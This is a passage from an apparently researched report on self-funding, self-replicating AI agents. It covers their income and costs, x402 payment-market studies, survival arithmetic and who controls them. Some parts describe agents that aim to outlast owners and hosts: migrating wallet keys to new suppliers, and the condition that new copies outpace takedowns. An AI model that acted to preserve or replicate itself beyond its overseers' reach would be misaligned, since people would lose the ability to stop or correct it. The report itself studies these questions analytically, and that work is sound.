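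The farewells are a language model's attempts at wit, so they are weak evidence about any particular agent, but a lack of paying customers comes up repeatedly. The agent that lasted 950 cycles offered a service that nobody called. Another answered five calls, all free. A third spent $2.61 building a website that was supposed to pay people for watching advertisements. None of the 20 messages clearly mentions income from a customer. Several agents seem to have built something that worked but found nobody who wanted it, a problem that lower inference costs would not have fixed.

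samiopenlife, in *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, describes an agent that did find a customer. It earned $50 in its second week for building a bot for a client, and nothing after that. The spending figure equals 79 days at the agent's budget of $30 a day, so it may be an estimate. At that rate the $50 paid for 40 hours. The post does not present the agent as an Automaton, and an agent with a smaller budget would have lost less. But someone was willing to cover the loss for 79 days, whereas an Automaton without a sponsor would have stopped as soon as its deposit ran out.

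### An open agent on a single cloud

Anyone can copy the Automaton's code, but the agents buy their servers, model calls and domain names from Conway Cloud. If Conway suspended an agent's account, the agent could lose its server and its model at the same time, as a Spore agent would have if Phala had cut it off. TENNET could choose from five hosting companies, but ordering from them was awkward. Conway made ordering much easier by offering everything from a single supplier, through a service built for programs to use.

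Conway still needs a person with a bank card. An agent can order a server without proving anyone's identity because Conway deals with the suppliers, whom Wen paid with his credit cards in February 2026. The models on offer included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, which only their developers and approved partners can run. If one of those developers stopped serving Conway, every agent that relied on its model would have to switch. Kimi K2.5, which Conway also offered, carries less of this risk because anyone with enough hardware can download and run it.

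Wen's main defence of the project, as he told his interviewer, was that it was safer to develop such agents in public, where others could watch them change, than in private. That openness covers the agent's code, but it doesn't let outsiders see Conway's accounts or influence whom it serves. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, had wider objections to releasing such agents. In the README, Wen announced that he had bought more servers for Conway Cloud, which gives the agents more capacity but leaves them dependent on the same host. TBPN Digest reported that Conway had announced no company and no outside funding, so it was unclear what kind of organisation the host was.

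A better answer is that the agents could switch to other suppliers. OpenRouter sells model calls for crypto, and SporeStack, which hosts Mycelium, lets programs order servers. An Automaton can edit its own code, so it could in principle adapt itself to use both. Another company could also build a cloud that works with the same software. To move, an agent would have to copy its wallet key and memory to the new server while it could still afford to run the old one. The README describes no second supplier and no procedure for moving, so each agent would have to work this out for itself.

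It is unclear whether Conway Cloud was still taking orders in late 2026. If it had closed, an agent with stablecoins in its wallet and a copy of its key stored elsewhere could start again with another supplier, but an agent that had spent all its money on credits would have nothing to pay with.

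## Do these agents earn more than they cost?

None of the three main projects has published accounts that show an agent covering its own costs. The table below sets out the public record.

| | Truth Terminal | Spore.fun | Automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Source of income** | Gifts of bitcoin and memecoins | Sales of the agents' own memecoins | Customers and trading, according to the design |
| **Recorded income** | About $50,000 in bitcoin, plus tokens nominally worth $43 million in January 2025 | Unknown; the original agent's wallet held $114,072 in May 2025 | Unknown; one agent had $7.61 in credits left |
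| **Running cost** | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Who paid the bills** | Unknown; Ayrey controlled the money | The agents, according to the design; no payments identified | Agents or their creators bought credits; Wen also used his own credit cards |
| **Break-even shown?** | No | No | No |

Truth Terminal received far more money than it costs to run a chatbot. Andreessen's $50,000 alone would pay for more than five years of inference on an inexpensive model, at the reported rate of $1 an hour. But the money was a gift, and Ayrey decided how to spend it.

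Agents that looked for customers seem to have done much worse. The clearest case is samiopenlife's agent (not in the table), which earned back only about 2 per cent of its costs.

### How long $114,072 would last

Dividing the estimated spendable part of the original Spore agent's balance by its daily cost gives the number of days the money would last.

Inference at a dollar an hour comes to $24 a day. For hosting, AgentMarketIndex's *What 1,000 agent workflow runs cost* (2026) gives a current price from Apify, a service that runs web-scraping programs. Apify charges 20 cents an hour for one gigabyte of memory, or $4.80 a day for a program that never stops, which brings the daily bill to $28.80. The hosting figure is an ordinary server price used in place of an enclave price, but it has little effect on the total. If hosting cost half as much, the daily bill would fall by only 8 per cent,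 to $26.40.

If the agent still held a tenth of its own token, SPORE, about $110,000 of the balance was in SPORE and only $4,072 was in anything else. The runway then depends on what the SPORE would fetch:

- If the agent could sell all its SPORE at the latest price, the $114,072 would last 3,961 days, or almost 11 years.
- If it sold the SPORE into a liquidity pool with $50,000 on the other side, it would receive about $34,400. With the other $4,072, that would last about three years and eight months.
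- If it could not sell any SPORE, it would have 141 days.

The pool size in the second case is invented, because Hu and Rong don't report the real one. The $4,072 is also uncertain, because SPORE's reported market value of $1.1 million is rounded. The true value could be between $1.05 million and $1.15 million, so the agent may have held anywhere from almost nothing to $9,000 in other currencies.

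A dollar an hour may be too high an estimate for an agent that mainly writes short replies. The Spore agent posted about 143 times a day in early 2025. If each post cost two cents in inference, the daily bill including hosting would be under $8, and $4,072 would last about 17 months. The agent stopped posting roughly eight months after Hu and Rong recorded its balance. That is between the two estimates of 141 days and 17 months, so it may have run out of money.

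Waiting to sell would have been expensive. By late November 2026, a tenth of the SPORE supply would have sold for around $3,400 to $4,300, enough for four or five months at $28.80 a day. Eighteen months earlier, the same tokens might have paid for several years.

### How much software spends

An Automaton is meant to sell services, and x402 lets it charge other programs without a bank account. Blockchains record these payments, so researchers can estimate the market's size. Their estimates range from a few thousand dollars a month to $2.6 billion, mainly because they count different things.

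In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026), who works for the blockchain analytics company TRM Labs, counted 198.9 million x402 payments since May 2025. They totaled about $52.7 million, an average of about 26 cents each. The count covers three blockchains, Base, Solana and Polygon, and includes every payment handled by a known facilitator, a service that submits the buyer's signed payment to the blockchain and pays the transaction fee.

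Much of this was not trade. Hodge was left with $25.62 million after removing addresses that paid themselves, bulk payments from only one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten different buyers.

Hodge then estimated how much of the remainder came from AI agents. Blockchain records don't show whether a payment came from an agent or from a simple script that makes a purchase every hour, so Hodge applied two tests to the payers. The looser test counts a payer as an agent if its payments average less than a dollar and vary in size. The stricter one also requires the payer to keep paying for months and either appear in a public registry of agents or buy from more than one seller. Hodge estimated the agents' share at 7.5 per cent with the looser test and 0.6 per cent with the stricter one, or about $1.9 million and $154,000 over the whole period. Hodge acknowledges that both tests would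 miss an agent that buys the same service at the same price every time.

Who is buying matters less for a self-funding agent than for a study of AI commerce, because a dollar from a script pays for as much hosting as one from another agent. The $25.62 million is therefore a closer estimate of the potential market than the agents' share of it, provided that the payments came from real customers.

*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study of 136.7 million payments on Base worth $44.1 million between September 2025 and June 2026, gives reasons to doubt that such payments are all real sales. Because facilitators cover the transaction fees, a project can inflate its payment count almost for free. For example, an operator can put a dollar in each of 100 wallets, have the wallets buy from an address it also controls, and then return the money to the wallets. It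 can repeat this indefinitely with the same $100, and each purchase looks like a sale.

The researchers looked for such loops by tracing where each wallet's money came from and where the seller sent it afterwards. They classified 21 per cent of payments as fictitious, meaning that a wallet paid itself or the money never left a closed group. Another 64 per cent stayed within a group of linked wallets. Some of those may be legitimate, since a company that manages wallets for many customers can produce the same pattern. The remaining 15 per cent went to recipients with no visible link to the payer.

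At most $20.3 million was independent spending, and the researchers could trace only $187,861 to services they could name. The true amount of independent spending could be anywhere between those figures. The upper limit is not far from Hodge's $25.62 million, although the studies cover different periods and blockchains.

The analytics company Chainalysis has published a more optimistic account of the same market. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the company counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. More than 87 per cent were for less than ten cents. The number of payments doesn't measure their total value, and it must include many of the payments that Ling and colleagues classified as fictitious or internal, because it covers the same blockchain and most of the same months.

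Chainalysis also found that about 90 per cent of the active wallets it examined received another deposit within 30 days. It takes this as a sign that developers are using agents for ongoing work, which seems reasonable. But it also means that the typical buyer is an agent spending money that people give it. Such agents are not self-funding, though they could be customers for one that is.

The $2.6 billion figure comes from *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) by Bitquery, a blockchain data company. Bitquery counted all payments made with the type of signed authorisation x402 uses on five blockchains in August 2026, but other businesses use the same method. One contract that moves stablecoins between blockchains accounted for 88 per cent of the money, and Bitquery concludes that almost none of the total came from AI agents. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* puts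 x402's volume since May 2025 at only $15.0 million after adjustments.

These totals can't be added together, because many of the same payments appear in several of them. They also can't be combined with the figures from AgentMarketIndex, a website that tracks services sold to agents, because those figures don't measure payments. On 5 December 2026, AgentMarketIndex's *How AI agent services make money* valued 30 days of calls to 97,660 services at $87,487 by multiplying the number of calls each service reported by its advertised price. If a service offered free calls or discounts, it earned less than this calculation suggests.

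That works out to about 90 cents per service, but a few large services raise the average. Three days earlier, when the total was $74,931, AgentMarketIndex attributed $36,668 of it to a single service that charged two cents a call. The top three services accounted for three quarters of the total, and the other 96,000 or so averaged 19 cents each for the month.

### What a seller can expect

Sellers far outnumber buyers. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 84,314 sellers and 16,892 buyers on Base in a 30-day period ending in early August. The buyers spent $639,049 through known facilitators, an average of less than $8 per seller.

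Most sellers earned less than the average. According to Bitquery, the median seller on Base took in $2.50 in August, and two in five took in less than a dollar. Ling and colleagues found a median lifetime income of $3.96 among sellers in Coinbase's catalogue of x402 services that had ever received a payment. A developer who buys from their own service once to test it also counts as a paid seller, which helps explain the low figures.

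An agent that costs $28.80 a day needs $864 over 30 days. At two cents a call, it would have to sell 1,440 calls a day, or one a minute around the clock, assuming that answering them adds nothing to its costs. If such agents captured all the business in AgentMarketIndex's December figure, it would support 101 of them. The spending that Jin and colleagues measured would support about 740. Hodge estimates that AI agents themselves spend about $5,000 to $11,000 a month through x402, which would support between five and twelve. All of these totals are below the thousands of Automatons that Wen spoke of in February.

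These limits apply to only one channel, and an agent can also earn money by selling to people, trading or collecting tips. x402 is also growing in some respects, with Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google among the members of its foundation. But AgentMarketIndex recorded about 415,000 payments in the week to 4 December, 26 per cent fewer than in the week before, so an agent can't count on steady growth to cover its costs.

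Sellers also benefit from a subsidy that may not last. Bitquery found that nearly all facilitators charge nothing, although the largest one on Base spends about a fifth of a typical payment on transaction fees. If facilitators passed on that cost, sellers of very cheap calls would lose a noticeable part of their income.

A small group of sellers seems to be doing much better. Of the 95 sellers on Base that took 1,000 or more payments in July, 97 per cent were still trading in August, compared with under 5 per cent of those with fewer than ten payments. Some of the busy sellers may be part of closed loops, and some that disappeared may have changed address. Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest that an agent that finds regular customers can keep them for at least a month.

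### Whether models can do paid work

Low sales could mean that agents' work isn't good enough, or that there is too little demand for it. The Remote Labor Index tests quality by giving agents complete freelance projects, such as 3D animation, game development and architectural design. Qu and colleagues cite a success rate of 2.5 per cent for a leading agent of late 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the score is a poor guide to what they can do now.

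A higher success rate makes an agent profitable only if attempts are cheap enough. Suppose a client pays $100 for an acceptable job and each attempt costs the agent $10. At a success rate of 2.5 per cent, the agent brings in an average of $2.50 per attempt, a loss of $7.50. It breaks even at 10 per cent and makes a profit of $40 per attempt at 50 per cent. Qu and colleagues point out that researchers lack good benchmarks that measure both income and costs, so a high score for finished work does not show that an agent would make a profit.

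An agent reportedly published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, which would almost exactly cover a week's costs at $28.80 a day. That is about ten cents a post, so the agent made a profit only if each post cost less than that to write. The money also came through a publishing platform, which may require an account holder with a bank account, and one good week doesn't show that the income would last.

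Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, has two tests in which an agent runs a whole business. In its simulation Vending-Bench, a model manages a vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. In the second version, the model starts with $500 and runs the business for a simulated year. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished this version with an average of about $8,000.

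In Project Vend, Andon Labs and Anthropic had Claude models run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first trial, in 2025, the model lost money, partly because it sold metal cubes below cost and gave staff discounts on request. With newer models and better tools, the shop was making money in most weeks by the end of the year.

Both tests support the view that a model can run a simple business at a profit. They are weaker evidence that an agent could fund itself, because these agents had owners. In Project Vend, Anthropic provided the premises, the model and a building full of curious customers, and people stocked the shelves. An agent without an owner would have to pay for these things or manage without them.

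### Competition from other copies of the same model

Better models do not necessarily make an agent profitable, because competitors can rent them too. Suppose an agent sells a report for a dollar that costs it 40 cents to produce. Competitors can use the same model to sell the same report for 80 cents, then 60, then 45, until the price barely covers the cheapest seller's costs. If a new model halves those costs, it does so for every seller, so the price falls again and most of the benefit goes to customers.

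An agent with no legal identity is unlikely to be the cheapest seller. It can buy only from suppliers that accept crypto, and it may have to pay a reseller's margin on the model. It can't easily sign a long contract for a discount or borrow money to get through a bad month. If these disadvantages raise its costs from 40 cents to 48 cents per report, it loses three cents on each one once the price falls to 45 cents, while an owned agent still makes five.

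A self-funding agent may also be unable to reach the customers who pay the most. Daodu (2026) reported in *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* that Amazon had blocked Muse, a shopping agent from Meta, two weeks after its launch in September. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself as an AI agent. JPMorgan Chase has barred outside agents from its customers' accounts. The company Proof has proposed a way for websites to check whom an agent represents, using a government identity document and a biometric signature. Muse could in principle pass such a check because it has a user, but an agent with no person behind it could not.

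The x402 market is a reasonable place to test the argument, since entry is cheap and sellers generally don't have to identify themselves. Ling and colleagues found that two operators had used templates to generate 77 per cent of the listings in Coinbase's catalogue. These 19,496 listings had earned about $2,234 in total, or 11 cents each. Such low earnings are roughly what we would expect from the argument if anyone can copy a service, but the listings may also have failed because nobody wanted them at any price.

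Prices are also close to some measures of cost. At Apify's rates, a two-minute job costs about 0.7 cents with one gigabyte of memory and 2.7 cents with four, which is often needed to operate a web browser. The busiest service in AgentMarketIndex's list charges two cents a call. Before paying for any inference, a competitor could make a profit at that price on the one-gigabyte job but not on the four-gigabyte one. Buying data can cost much more than computing. In AgentMarketIndex's worked example, a month of 1,000 jobs a day costs $200 for computing with one gigabyte, but $3,450 if the supplier charges for each result.

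But the argument assumes that all sellers offer the same thing. A seller with useful private data, a good reputation or customers who don't want to switch can charge more than its costs. The high survival rate among busy sellers and the concentration of income in a few services both fit this. An agent could acquire such an advantage, but renting a capable model won't provide it.

The argument also leaves out one advantage of having no owner: an agent that exists to keep running doesn't need to make a profit. A business owner expects a return and may close a service that only breaks even. In the example, if owners want a profit of at least ten cents per report, they won't sell for less than 50 cents, so the agent without an owner can charge 49 cents and survive despite its higher costs. This works only if the agent's extra costs are less than the profit that owners demand. It helps less against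 hobbyists, who may be happy to lose a few dollars a month on a service they enjoy running.

### Whether a small profit is enough

The $28.80 daily bill assumes an agent that runs inference around the clock. An agent can instead stay idle until somebody pays it. Jin and colleagues found that some x402 projects had handled payment failures by delivering nothing until the payment went through. A seller that does this can charge more than the inference cost of each call and risk only its hosting bill.

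If hosting costs $5 a month and the agent makes one cent on each call after paying for inference, it needs 500 paid calls a month, or about 17 a day. The median seller on Base couldn't cover that hosting bill, as its total income is $2.50 a month. But 356 sellers took at least 100 payments in July, and 95 of them took at least 1,000. The market could therefore support some small agents of this kind, even if it could not support thousands of busy ones.

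The profit does not have to be regular either. An agent with the same $5 hosting bill could do one job a year that brings in $60 after costs and sit idle otherwise. A few successful trades or a popular article might also cover the bill. This is probably the best case for self-funding at present, and it requires a cheap server and an occasional customer but no advance in AI.

Finding that customer is difficult because a sleeping agent doesn't advertise, look for new work or notice when a competitor cuts its price. Each of these would require inference that nobody has paid for in advance. If the agent spends 20 cents a day looking for work, its monthly costs rise from $5 to $11, and it needs 1,100 paid calls instead of 500. In July, at most 95 sellers on Base had that many.

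## How long an agent and its successors can last

An agent can keep running by spending its existing balance or by earning at least as much as it spends, and its successors can continue after it stops. Most of the agents described so far were meant to cover their own costs or leave successors, but the available records mainly show them spending the balance they already had.

### Living off a balance

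Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLife*, ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. The research team includes the people who built the picture-selling contracts. The agents had no assigned task and were supposed to keep themselves going. They started with a balance of $600, but none earned enough to continue before the money ran out. From 9 May 2026, the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day instead.

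Early on, one agent spent most of its daily budget on wake-ups that achieved nothing. Its schedule woke it every five minutes, dozens of times a night, at a few cents each time, until the researchers lengthened the interval.

On day 85, a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays by an agent called sami. That equals eight hours of the allowance. Sami is probably the agent behind samiopenlife's post, which reported $50 from a client in its second week. The paper calls the $5 the first income that didn't come from a task the researchers had assigned, which may explain why it doesn't mention the $50.

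Masumori and colleagues blame the shortfall partly on the many websites that require a phone number or a test to prove the visitor is human. They also found that a model that could solve assigned problems well was much worse at finding problems whose solution would keep it running.

Creating child servers doesn't make an agent's balance last longer. In *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026) simulated a fleet of self-copying seedboxes similar to Mycelium. They ran the real server software against imitations of the Bitcoin network and the host SporeStack. In one run, the first server had €10,000 and no income. At €98 per server for 30 days, this was enough to run one server for 3,061 days, or more than eight years. Instead, the fleet grew to 33 servers within 25 days, and the last one stopped on day 153.

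The software followed a stricter version of TENNET's rule that a parent pays for its own survival first. With the default settings, a server could create a child only if it would have enough money left for 90 days. A server with enough for 200 days would give its child 86 days' worth and keep 114. It could not then create another, because that required 160 days' worth. The median server lasted 90 days, as the rule would suggest.

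The advantage of a larger fleet is that it can survive the loss of one server and share more files at once.

### Living off income

An agent that covers its costs on average may still need a large reserve. If it costs $11 a month to run and earns $144 from one job a year, it makes a profit of $12 a year, but it may need up to $132 in reserve to keep running until the payment arrives.

A more capable model doesn't necessarily help an agent last longer. In *The Energy Society* (2026), every token a simulated agent generated drew down the budget that kept it running. The larger models consistently used more than they gained, even when the researchers removed their extra per-token charge.

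In Dogariu and Pouwelse's second run, a lineage with steady income had 268 births and 190 deaths over 510 simulated days. Once the fleet had grown, it stayed at roughly 40 to 80 servers. But the researchers had set the income at ten times the rent, partly because their test network lost about half of the payments. They present the run as a test of the software under favourable conditions, not as evidence that such a fleet could cover its own costs.

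Total income also rose with the number of servers, so a new server never took customers from an old one, but real demand is limited. If customers spend $60 a month on a service and each copy costs $5 a month to host, the income can pay for at most 12 copies, however quickly they multiply.

### When successors keep a line going

Qu and colleagues give a condition for a lineage to persist:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

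The first term is the rate at which new instances start, and the second is the rate at which others remove them. If ten start each month and others remove six, the lineage grows by four instances a month.

This condition leaves out instances that stop because they cannot pay. If another seven run out of money that month, the lineage shrinks by three even though it meets the condition. The paper treats break-even as a separate requirement and in one passage counts only "viable" new instances, but a lineage needs new instances to outnumber removals and bankruptcies combined.

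The Delft fleet without income, for example, easily met the condition while it was growing, because nobody removed any of its servers, but it still died out. The rate of new starts also depends on money. Qu and colleagues expect an agent to reproduce once its capital exceeds a set budget, so a lineage that stops earning will soon stop reproducing.

Some of the new instances must also reproduce. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) counts only offspring that can do so, so Fortune Cat's 371 temporary workers probably would not count.

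Even a lineage that grows on average can die out by chance. Mathematicians study this with a branching process, a model in which each member of a line leaves some number of successors, independently of the others. In a simple version, an agent leaves two successors with probability p and otherwise leaves none. Let q be the probability that a line starting from one agent eventually dies out. This can happen in two ways:

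- The agent leaves no successors, with probability 1 − p.
- It leaves two, with probability p, and both of their lines die out, with probability q × q.

Adding these gives:

q = (1 − p) + p × q²

The equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = (1 − p)/p. The chance that the line has died out starts at zero and rises with each generation toward the smaller solution, which is (1 − p)/p when p is above one half. If p is one half or less, extinction is certain.

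With p = 0.6, an agent leaves 1.2 successors on average, so the expected number of agents grows by a fifth each generation. Yet the line dies out with probability 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. Lines that die out usually do so early. The first agent leaves no successors in 40 per cent of cases, and about half of all lines have ended by the second generation. If a line grows to ten living agents, its chance of dying out is only about 2 per cent, because all ten agents' lines would have to end.

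### Spore.fun's births

The births that Hu and Rong report for Spore.fun give these averages:

| Generation | Agents | Children | Children per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The 14 agents had 13 children, an average of 0.93. Every agent except the founder is another agent's child, so any line that has stopped reproducing has one fewer birth than it has members. Its average depends only on how many agents there were, and would be 0.5 for a line that ended after two agents and 0.999 for one that ended after 1,000. An average close to one is therefore not evidence that slightly better agents could have kept the line going. Even a line with p = 0.6 would average less than one if it died out through bad luck.

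The averages for separate generations are more informative. Each generation's size multiplied by its average number of successors per agent gives the size of the next, so the line ends if any generation averages zero, however well earlier ones did. The average fell from 3 to 0.25 in two generations. With so few agents, some of that fall could be chance, but conditions were also getting worse. The original token lost almost 99 per cent of its value between 1 January and mid-May 2025, and Hu and Rong refer to a "meme-coin winter".

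The simple branching process fits Spore.fun poorly. It assumes that p stays constant and that agents reproduce independently of one another, but a fall in demand for memecoins made reproduction harder for all the agents at once.

### Copies that fail together

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) describes an AI lineage as many copies that share a model's weights, data and infrastructure, and whose revenue can pay for more copies. Sharing makes each new copy cheap, but one problem can affect every copy.

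Suppose that all the copies sell to the same customers, and that each year there is a 30 per cent chance of a slump bad enough to shut them all down. However many copies there are, the line survives five years only if there is no slump in that time. The chance of that is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent, and over ten years it falls below 3 per cent.

The result would be very different if the agents' risks were independent. If ten agents each had a 30 per cent chance of failing each year and left no successors, the chance that at least one was still running after five years would be about 84 per cent.

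In one arrangement that Qu and colleagues describe, copies of an agent share a wallet. If one copy has a bad month, the others can cover its bills, but this doesn't help if they all lose their income together, because they all draw on the same shrinking balance. Agents in *The Energy Society* also helped each other when the rules favoured cooperation. They donated from their own budgets to restart others, sometimes shutting themselves down as a result, which TENNET's survival-first rule would not have allowed.

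Reserves protect better against a shared slump than extra copies do. A three-month slump shuts down only the copies without enough saved to pay for three months of hosting. In the second Delft run, the simulation stopped all income when the fleet reached 60 servers and restored it when the number fell to 40, because the researchers' computer could not handle many more. The fleet survived these slumps, but real customers may not return before every server has shut down.

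All the servers in the Delft design are rented from SporeStack, and Dogariu and Pouwelse note that a price rise there would delay reproduction across the whole fleet.

### Selection or a hot market

Selection improves a population only if inherited differences affect which agents reproduce. Adam and Eve had more children per agent than any other Spore generation. Better inherited settings might explain this, but it could also be because the two launched when speculators were buying almost any new agent's token.

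In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that can separate selection from chance. Each run had 20 agents that used the same language model but different written instructions. In each of 25 rounds, they all received the same arithmetic problem. An agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer. If it went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, using a rewritten version of the instructions from one of the five most profitable agents. The agents were not told how the market worked or whether their answers were right.

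One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, and accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. Another charged one unit per token of output and did not penalise mistakes, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent. Shorter answers cost less in the second market, so instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" spread, even though they made the answers worse.

In a third version, the researchers removed two agents at random each round and copied randomly chosen survivors. An average of only 6.7 of the 20 founding lines remained at the end, although no agent had any advantage, so the disappearance of most lines is weak evidence of selection. Accuracy also rose, from 38 to 67 per cent. With only ten runs, the rise was not statistically significant, but it may mean that rewriting tends to make instructions more careful even when nothing rewards care. If so, some improvement over the generations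 would not prove selection either.

The market that charged for tokens also shows that a population can adapt while still losing money. In the last round, agents still used an average of 160 tokens per answer and earned 100 units, a loss of 60. The population survived because each replacement started with another 1,000 units, as if an investor kept funding new agents after the old ones failed.

Luck has a larger effect when servers use early income to pay for later children. In the second Delft run, the simulation divided income among the servers at random. Those that happened to receive more than average early on could have children and still keep a large reserve, and some lasted over 500 days.

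The Delft servers also inherited a "caution" setting, which determined how much money they kept after creating a child server. Dogariu and Pouwelse conclude that selection favoured low caution, because less cautious servers reproduced about 50 per cent faster while income was flowing and did not die more often when it stopped. But at day 450, the most cautious group made up 43 per cent of the fleet and the least cautious 40 per cent. The first server had a middling value, so random changes alone would have spread its descendants towards both ends. A comparison run with random births and deaths, like the one Pilgrim and colleagues used, would help show how much of the change came from selection.

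No controlled comparison of agents' settings exists for Spore.fun. In the existing record, the effects of the settings can't be separated from those of the launch date, the launch method and the developers' repairs. A fair test would launch agents with different settings at the same time, under the same rules, and repeat this in both rising and falling markets. If the same settings did well each time, that would be evidence of an inherited advantage.

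### Tierra, Avida and the end of novelty

Even real selection may stop producing anything new. Tierra and Avida, the closed worlds that Hu and Rong compared with Spore.fun, are well-known examples. Ray (1991), who built Tierra, hoped that its programs would grow more diverse and complex, as animals did in the Cambrian explosion. Hyper-parasites appeared after the first parasites, and *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) shows a hyper-parasite capturing a parasite's processor and using it to copy itself.

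In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish measured the complexity of programs from one Tierra run by changing their instructions and checking whether they behaved differently. Over six billion executed instructions, programs grew from 80 to as many as 526 instructions, but their complexity did not increase. In one of the 80-instruction programs from the start of the run, 62 positions affected its behaviour, compared with 28 in a later program of 397 instructions.

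Avida gave its programs extra processor time for solving arithmetic problems. The programs became more complex, but Standish counts Avida among the systems that eventually stopped producing anything new. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017), a review of such systems, found none with a lasting drive towards greater diversity and complexity. It suggests that copying, mutation and selection alone are not enough to produce one.

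Hu and Rong thought an open environment might keep producing novelty, but Ray had already tried something similar by building a version of Tierra to run across the internet. By the time Standish wrote, that version had not produced growing complexity either. Spore.fun's market did produce unexpected events, such as the snipers' attacks, but every agent was judged only by the price of its token.

A wider range of tasks may help. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that started with random 32-byte programs, some of which came to copy themselves. Programs that solved a mathematical problem had more chances to interact with others, and so to copy themselves. Populations that faced one complex problem in isolation consistently failed to progress. When the researchers divided the programs among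 32 problems of varying difficulty and let a few interact across the groups, solutions to easy problems spread and became starting points for solving harder ones.

Copying could also get in the way of useful work. The first programs to copy themselves successfully in this experiment used all 32 bytes to do so, and the number of solved problems therefore fell as they spread. The number recovered when a more compact copying method left room for other code.

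The form of inheritance also affects how long a lineage can last. Hintze points out that exact copying preserves a lineage but gives selection no variation to act on. In Hintze's experiment, a small language model wrote out the program that would train its child, and its mistakes acted as mutations. In the first version, 14 or 15 of the 20 offspring in each generation were exact copies, and every mutation in the others was fatal because it broke the code. Changes to written instructions are much less likely to break an agent. Pilgrim and colleagues generated 1,751 sets of instructions by rewriting, and every agent still submitted an answer in every round.

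An Automaton parent also passes on written instructions, and it can send each child to look for different customers. Its lineage can therefore adapt more than a Spore agent's could, if some of the easier jobs pay enough to keep the first few generations running.

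## Who owns, profits from and answers for these agents

The owner of a business can normally spend its money, keep its profits and close it down, and anyone the business harms knows whom to sue. With self-funding agents, different people often hold these powers and duties, so whether an agent has an owner can depend on which of them is meant.

| | Who can spend its money | Who gets any surplus | Who can stop it | Whom a victim would probably sue |
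|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Truth Terminal** | Ayrey and the foundation | The foundation | Ayrey | Ayrey or the foundation |
| **Spore.fun** | The agent's program | The agent, and its parent through a share of its tokens | The developers or Phala | The developers or Phala |
| **Automaton** | The program, and probably whoever runs the machine | The agent, unless its creator takes the money | The creator or Conway, depending on where it runs | The creator, and perhaps Conway |
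| **Mycelium** | The operator | Nobody; spare donations pay for more servers | The operator or SporeStack | The operator |
| **Picture-selling contracts** | Only the contract's code | People who call the contract earn a little; the rest pays for copies | Nobody, unless the code allows it | The researchers, if anyone |

The last column is a guess based on who deployed or hosted each system, not on any court ruling. Only the picture-selling contracts come close to being ownerless in every column, and they can do little except make pictures, sell them and copy themselves.

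None of these agents has shown a lasting surplus, but people can still make money from them as long as somebody keeps funding an agent or trading a token linked to it. Conway sells credits on the same terms whether the money came from an agent's customer or from its creator. According to a PANews article republished by the crypto exchange MEXC, Wen was promised part of the trading fees from a token linked to the Automaton, and his repeated indirect interactions added to traders' excitement.

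### Three arrangements for successors

Qu and colleagues describe three ways of dividing money between a developer and an agent's successors:

- **Independent wallets.** Each successor keeps everything it earns. The developer gets nothing and cannot control the successors by taking their money away.
- **A shared wallet.** The developer sets up one wallet, and all the copies pay into it and spend from it. The developer can take out profits, and can also hinder the copies by emptying it.
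- **A private wallet with a tax.** Each successor pays its bills from its own wallet. When the balance passes a set level, the successor sends part of the excess to a second wallet that it shares with the developer.

The tax can take a larger share of a successor's profit than its stated rate. Suppose a successor makes $20 a month after costs and sends the developer half of any balance above $90 at the end of each month. Starting from $90, it pays $10 in the first month and keeps $100. In the second month it has $120 and pays $15. The payments keep rising towards $20, because money left over from earlier months counts as excess again. At a rate of 10 per cent, the successor could build up a reserve of about $270 instead of $110, but the developer would still eventually receive the successor's whole monthly profit. The successor can avoid this only by spending the money first, for example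 on another copy.

Qu and colleagues expect the shared wallet and the tax to appear before independent wallets because both pay the developer. But Spore.fun and the Automaton gave each child its own wallet, and neither design required the children to pay the developers. Phala and Conway could instead earn money by selling computing to the agents. Qu and colleagues also expect some people to release fully independent agents as experiments, much as others released Bitcoin and the free-software project GNU without a plan to profit.

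Payments to a developer also leave evidence of who benefits. Marino and Juels note in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) that investigators can sometimes identify the person behind an address when the money passes through an exchange that checks its customers' identities. A developer who collects a tax every month is therefore easier to find than one who launches an agent and never touches its money, though services that mix many people's coins can hide where the money went.

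### What the builders wanted

For *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people with experience of deploying decentralised agents, for 60 to 90 minutes each. They recruited participants by emailing known developers and asking interviewees for referrals. They also analysed ten recorded talks and panels, eight of them from a 2025 conference on agents and Ethereum. Such a sample can show what people in the field believe, but it leaves out most people who might lose money to an agent.

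The main motive was distrust of other people. One developer said that traders trust an agent with its own keys because no human can suddenly sell its tokens. Another argued that depositors need an enclave to be sure nobody has taken over the agent. A third interviewee liked that an agent could carry out a group's policy after its members had moved on, without anyone having to sign transactions at 3 a.m.

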